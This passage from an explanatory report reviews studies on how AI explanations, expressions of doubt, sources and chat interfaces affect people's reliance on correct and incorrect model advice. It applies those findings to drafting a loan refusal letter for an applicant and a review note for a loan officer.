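The researchers would also need lay people, general practitioners and specialists to do the same task. The task should be easy enough for each group to get a fair number of cases right without help, so that wrong advice could visibly lower their accuracy. The researchers would then count separately how often people accepted right and wrong advice, and record which wrong answers they gave.

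If a text helps people check the model, they should accept more of its right advice and less of its wrong advice, and the placebic text should not have this effect. If the text only persuades them, they should accept more of both, and the placebic text may persuade them almost as well. If the radiologists did better mainly because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, the advantage of longer explanations should shrink or disappear when the diagnoses are the same across explanations.

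Such an experiment would have to be large, because wrong advice is rare when a model is good. Suppose people accept 30% of wrong advice without text and 37% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 700 decisions about wrong advice in each group. If each person judged 20 cases and the model was wrong on 4 of them, that would take about 175 people per group, and more if some people were more inclined to accept advice than others. Spitzer and colleagues had about 25 radiologists in each group.

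Studying refused applicants would require a different experiment, since they don't choose whether to follow the model. For them, over-reliance would mean accepting a refusal that they could have had overturned. Researchers could give volunteers a fictional credit file and a refusal letter, and plant an error in some of the letters, such as a third late payment that isn't in the file. They could then compare how many people dispute the refusal when the letter gives its reasons in a short list and when it gives them in a fluent paragraph. If fewer people noticed the error in the paragraph, the lender would have a strong reason to keep to the list, even if applicants said they preferred the paragraph.

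## Choosing the wording and presentation

A lender that gives its reasons in words must decide how long the text should be, when to show it, how to express doubt, and whether to include points in the applicant's favour. Most research on these choices measures whether readers accept wrong advice, so it applies more directly to the loan officer than to the applicant.

### When checking is worth the effort

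Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a choice about effort. Accepting advice takes no work, while checking it does, so people check only when they expect to gain enough from it. In a simplified version of this theory, a person checks if:

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × value of catching the error > effort of checking

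Suppose the loan officer believes that 20% of the model's refusals are mistakes, that checking the file would reveal half of them, and that catching one saves an hour's work on a later complaint. Checking is then worth up to 6 minutes of his time (0.2 × 0.5 × 60), so a ten-minute check isn't worthwhile. If an explanation shows him where to look and cuts the check to two minutes, he should start checking.

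The researchers tested the theory in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of a maze's four exits was correct, with advice from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, seeing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, it reduced this over-reliance. Raising the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced it.

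Explanations in words did badly in these studies. When the AI gave its route as written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong exits about as often as they did with no explanation, presumably because the directions took so much effort to follow. But when the AI highlighted its route and the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

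A maze route is unusually easy to check because following it shows whether the exit is right, whereas no sentence about the applicant's credit use can show whether she will default. Vasconcelos and colleagues also designed the studies to keep trust from affecting the results, but a persuasive text may make errors seem less likely. If it lowers the officer's guess at the chance of an error from 20% to 5%, checking is worth only 1.5 minutes of his time. A good text therefore has to make errors easier to find without making them seem rarer than they are.

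### One side or both

An explanation can help readers find errors by including the case against the model's answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants were high school graduates, and few could solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and judged whether each answer was right. The participants were in five groups of 25, and each group saw a different kind of text.

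| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

People who read arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they also accepted fewer right answers than people who read only the arguments in favour.

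Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Their figures don't support this, because the group that saw no explanation had the highest share. They attribute that result to the participants' limited knowledge, but this doesn't explain the difference, since all five groups had limited knowledge. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted supports the conclusion slightly better. It was about 4 percentage points higher with one-sided explanations than with no explanation, but no higher with the full reasoning or the summary.

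The groups were also small, each judging only about 100 wrong answers, so two groups could easily differ by 10 points or more by chance. The study is a reason to try two-sided text, but it doesn't prove that such text works.

A choice based on readers' preferences would have favoured the one-sided text. Readers said it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 72% for the text that argued both sides and 57% for the full reasoning. However, a different language model wrote the one-sided arguments after DeepSeek R1 had answered.

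The lender needs only one extra sentence to give both sides. It doesn't need a language model to generate objections, because the calculation already shows that the applicant's income lowered the estimate.

### Length and expressions of doubt

A longer explanation takes more effort to check and can make the answer seem more reliable. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people read a language model's answer and estimate the chance that it was right. In one set of experiments, 179 people saw long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words), short ones (24 to 34 words), or just a statement of how sure the model was.

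People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that someone would rate a right answer higher than a wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, compared with 50% for guessing.

Expressions of doubt were more useful. People were least confident after reading "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure". The researchers also looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the probability the model assigned to its answer. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they told right answers from wrong ones better than readers of ordinary explanations did.

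Participants still didn't choose more accurate answers, because few knew enough to find better ones. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A loan officer who learns that an estimate is doubtful can at least ask the applicant for more information.

Any doubt expressed in an explanation should come from a calculation. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research by Harsha and colleagues in which language models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. If a language model writes the loan text, the lender should supply both the figure and the words to describe it. In the applicant's case, the 60% already expresses doubt, because if the estimate is accurate, about four in ten applicants like her would repay.

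A text can also explain why an estimate is uncertain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes work on this for automated fact-checking. A lender might write that an estimate is less certain than usual because the lender has made few loans to people with such a short credit history and such a high income. The lender would first have to check that this was true.

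Where uncertainty is shown also affects readers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing it in a language model's answers. Marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often but no better at detecting errors. Marking it on the answer as a whole made them less confident in their own final answers. Marking it on the relations stated in the answer led people to open fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they thought the marks made checking unnecessary. A single statement about the whole estimate therefore seems safer than a hedge in every sentence.

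In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who read specific warnings about health chatbots generally trusted the chatbots less, relative to ordinary web searches, than people who read a generic disclaimer. Adding an explanation of what causes the risks had no significant effect. These results concern trust rather than reliance.

### Sources and contradictions

Sources can make an error easier to find by showing the reader where to look. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from an AI that was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, and some with both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

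| Shown with the answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted wrong answers more often than right ones in the first row because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with the AI in both columns. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10 points, but most of that reduction disappeared when the AI also gave an explanation.

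When the AI was wrong, people took longer with sources alone (83 seconds) than with only the answer (53 seconds). Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a source link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Some of that difference may be because more careful people are more likely to open links.

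Contradictions can reveal an error without extra reading. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory and 83% when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

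A lender shouldn't hide contradictions in the data. If one credit report lists two late payments and another lists none, the loan officer needs to see both figures. A language model that obscures the discrepancy in a fluent paragraph would remove the best sign that something is wrong.

Even good sources help little if they are hard to check. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a system that splits a language model's answer into separate claims, matches them with evidence from scientific papers, and marks the unsupported ones. In a test, 26 researchers trusted the language model less with this system than with ordinary citations, but they didn't edit its text more. They were short of time, and their comments suggest that the extra detail cluttered the screen. Editing is only a rough measure of reliance, but the theory about effort would predict this result.

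### Letting people ask questions

In a chat, the officer could ask for the explanation he needs instead of reading everything. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants made a decision, saw advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and decided again. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore explanations through a dashboard, one of two scripted chats, or a chat with a language model.

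| Explanation | Kept a right answer when the advice was wrong | Switched from a wrong answer when the advice was right | Overall accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat about the person's own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 min |
| Language model chat | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 min |

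People abandoned right answers more often with every kind of explanation than with none. The language model chat had the largest effect, and people using it took almost three times as long as those given no explanation. They were also the worst of the four explanation groups at identifying which inputs mattered most to the AI. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. The 57% and 11% figures are based on few decisions, since the advice was wrong for only about three applicants in ten, but the difference between them is large.

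People who spent an hour on ten applications had time to check the AI's advice, so effort alone doesn't explain this result. Exploring the explanations may have given participants an illusion of understanding, as He and colleagues suggest. That would make errors seem less likely and so checking less worthwhile. The chats also explained the AI's advice but gave participants no new evidence about whether the applicant would repay.

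A chat is more useful to the applicant because she can ask how different figures would have affected the decision, as with TalkToModel, and she isn't relying on the chat to tell her whether the model is right.

### Showing text only when it is needed

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) varied the explanation according to how much the person trusted the AI at that moment. A simulated AI advised lay people on science questions and doctors on diagnosing patients from descriptions. After each case, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

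When trust was below 5, showing an explanation that supported the advice reduced under-reliance by 13–31%. When trust was above 8, showing reasons the advice might be wrong reduced over-reliance by 10–23%. Both generally helped less when people saw them every time instead of only at those trust levels, and always showing the supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

People with high trust also relied on the AI more appropriately when they had to wait ten seconds before making a final decision. This fits the theory, because someone who has to wait anyway saves less time by not checking. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not clearly help people with low trust.

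A lender would have trouble copying the full method. Its officers may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, so they have little basis for updating their trust after each case. The researchers also couldn't reliably infer trust from people's behaviour. And if an officer distrusts a model for good reason, showing him more arguments for its advice could do harm. A pause is easier to introduce, and the officer could use it to write down his own decision before he sees the estimate. Doing this seemed to protect doctors from deferring to the AI in the skin disease experiments.

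### Two versions of the loan text

Suppose the lender refuses the applicant automatically, and a loan officer reviews the case if she disputes the decision. Her letter could read:

> We have refused your loan application. Our computer model estimated a 60% chance that you would default, and we automatically refuse anyone above 30%.
>
> Three things raised your estimate compared with the average applicant, listed from most to least important:
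>
> - You are using 85% of your available credit. The average applicant uses 35%.
> - You have made 2 late payments. The average applicant has made fewer than one.
> - Your credit history is 3 years long. The average applicant's is 8 years long.
>
> Your income of 54,000 is above the average of 44,000 and lowered the estimate. The model used no other information.
>
> If you had been using 43% of your credit, with everything else the same, we would have approved this application.
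>
> If any of these figures is wrong, or if you want to tell us more about them, you can ask a loan officer to review the decision.

The legal notices described earlier would follow. If she asks for a review, the officer would first read her file and record his own decision, then see this:

> The estimated chance of default is 60%, and the limit is 30%. About 4 in 10 past borrowers with this estimate repaid.
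>
> This lowered the estimate, compared with the average applicant:
>
> - Income of 54,000; average 44,000 (payslip)
>
> These raised the estimate, largest effect first:
>
> - 85% of credit used; average 35% (credit report, page 2)
> - 2 late payments; average 0.4 (credit report, page 3)
> - Credit history of 3 years; average 8 (credit report, page 1)
>
> If she had made no late payments, the estimate would be 35%, still above the limit. If she used 43% of her credit or less, it would be below 30%.
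>
> The model has no information about her savings, why she paid late, or whether she is about to pay off any debt.

Both texts use the same contributions and reference case, so the applicant and the officer can discuss the same reasons. The letter uses full sentences because the applicant may never have seen such a decision. The officer's note has short entries in a fixed layout because he reads many of them.

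The letter begins with the reasons for the refusal because that is what she wants to know. The officer's note puts her income first because he might accept a wrong refusal too readily. The evidence for two-sided text is weak, but changing the order takes no extra work. The note also restates the 60% as the share of past borrowers who repaid, to remind him that many applicants refused at this level would have repaid.

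He gets page numbers because he has the file in front of him and can use them to check each figure in seconds. She can compare the figures with her own records, so her letter explains what to do if one is wrong.

The applicant's letter gives one change that would have led to approval and that she may be able to make. The officer needs to know what happens if a figure, such as the number of late payments, turns out to be wrong. If she shows that her insurer is about to refund a hospital bill she paid by credit card, he can work out whether the refund would bring her credit use down to 43%. The list of information the model lacks should prompt him to ask about such things, and the last line of her letter invites her to mention them.
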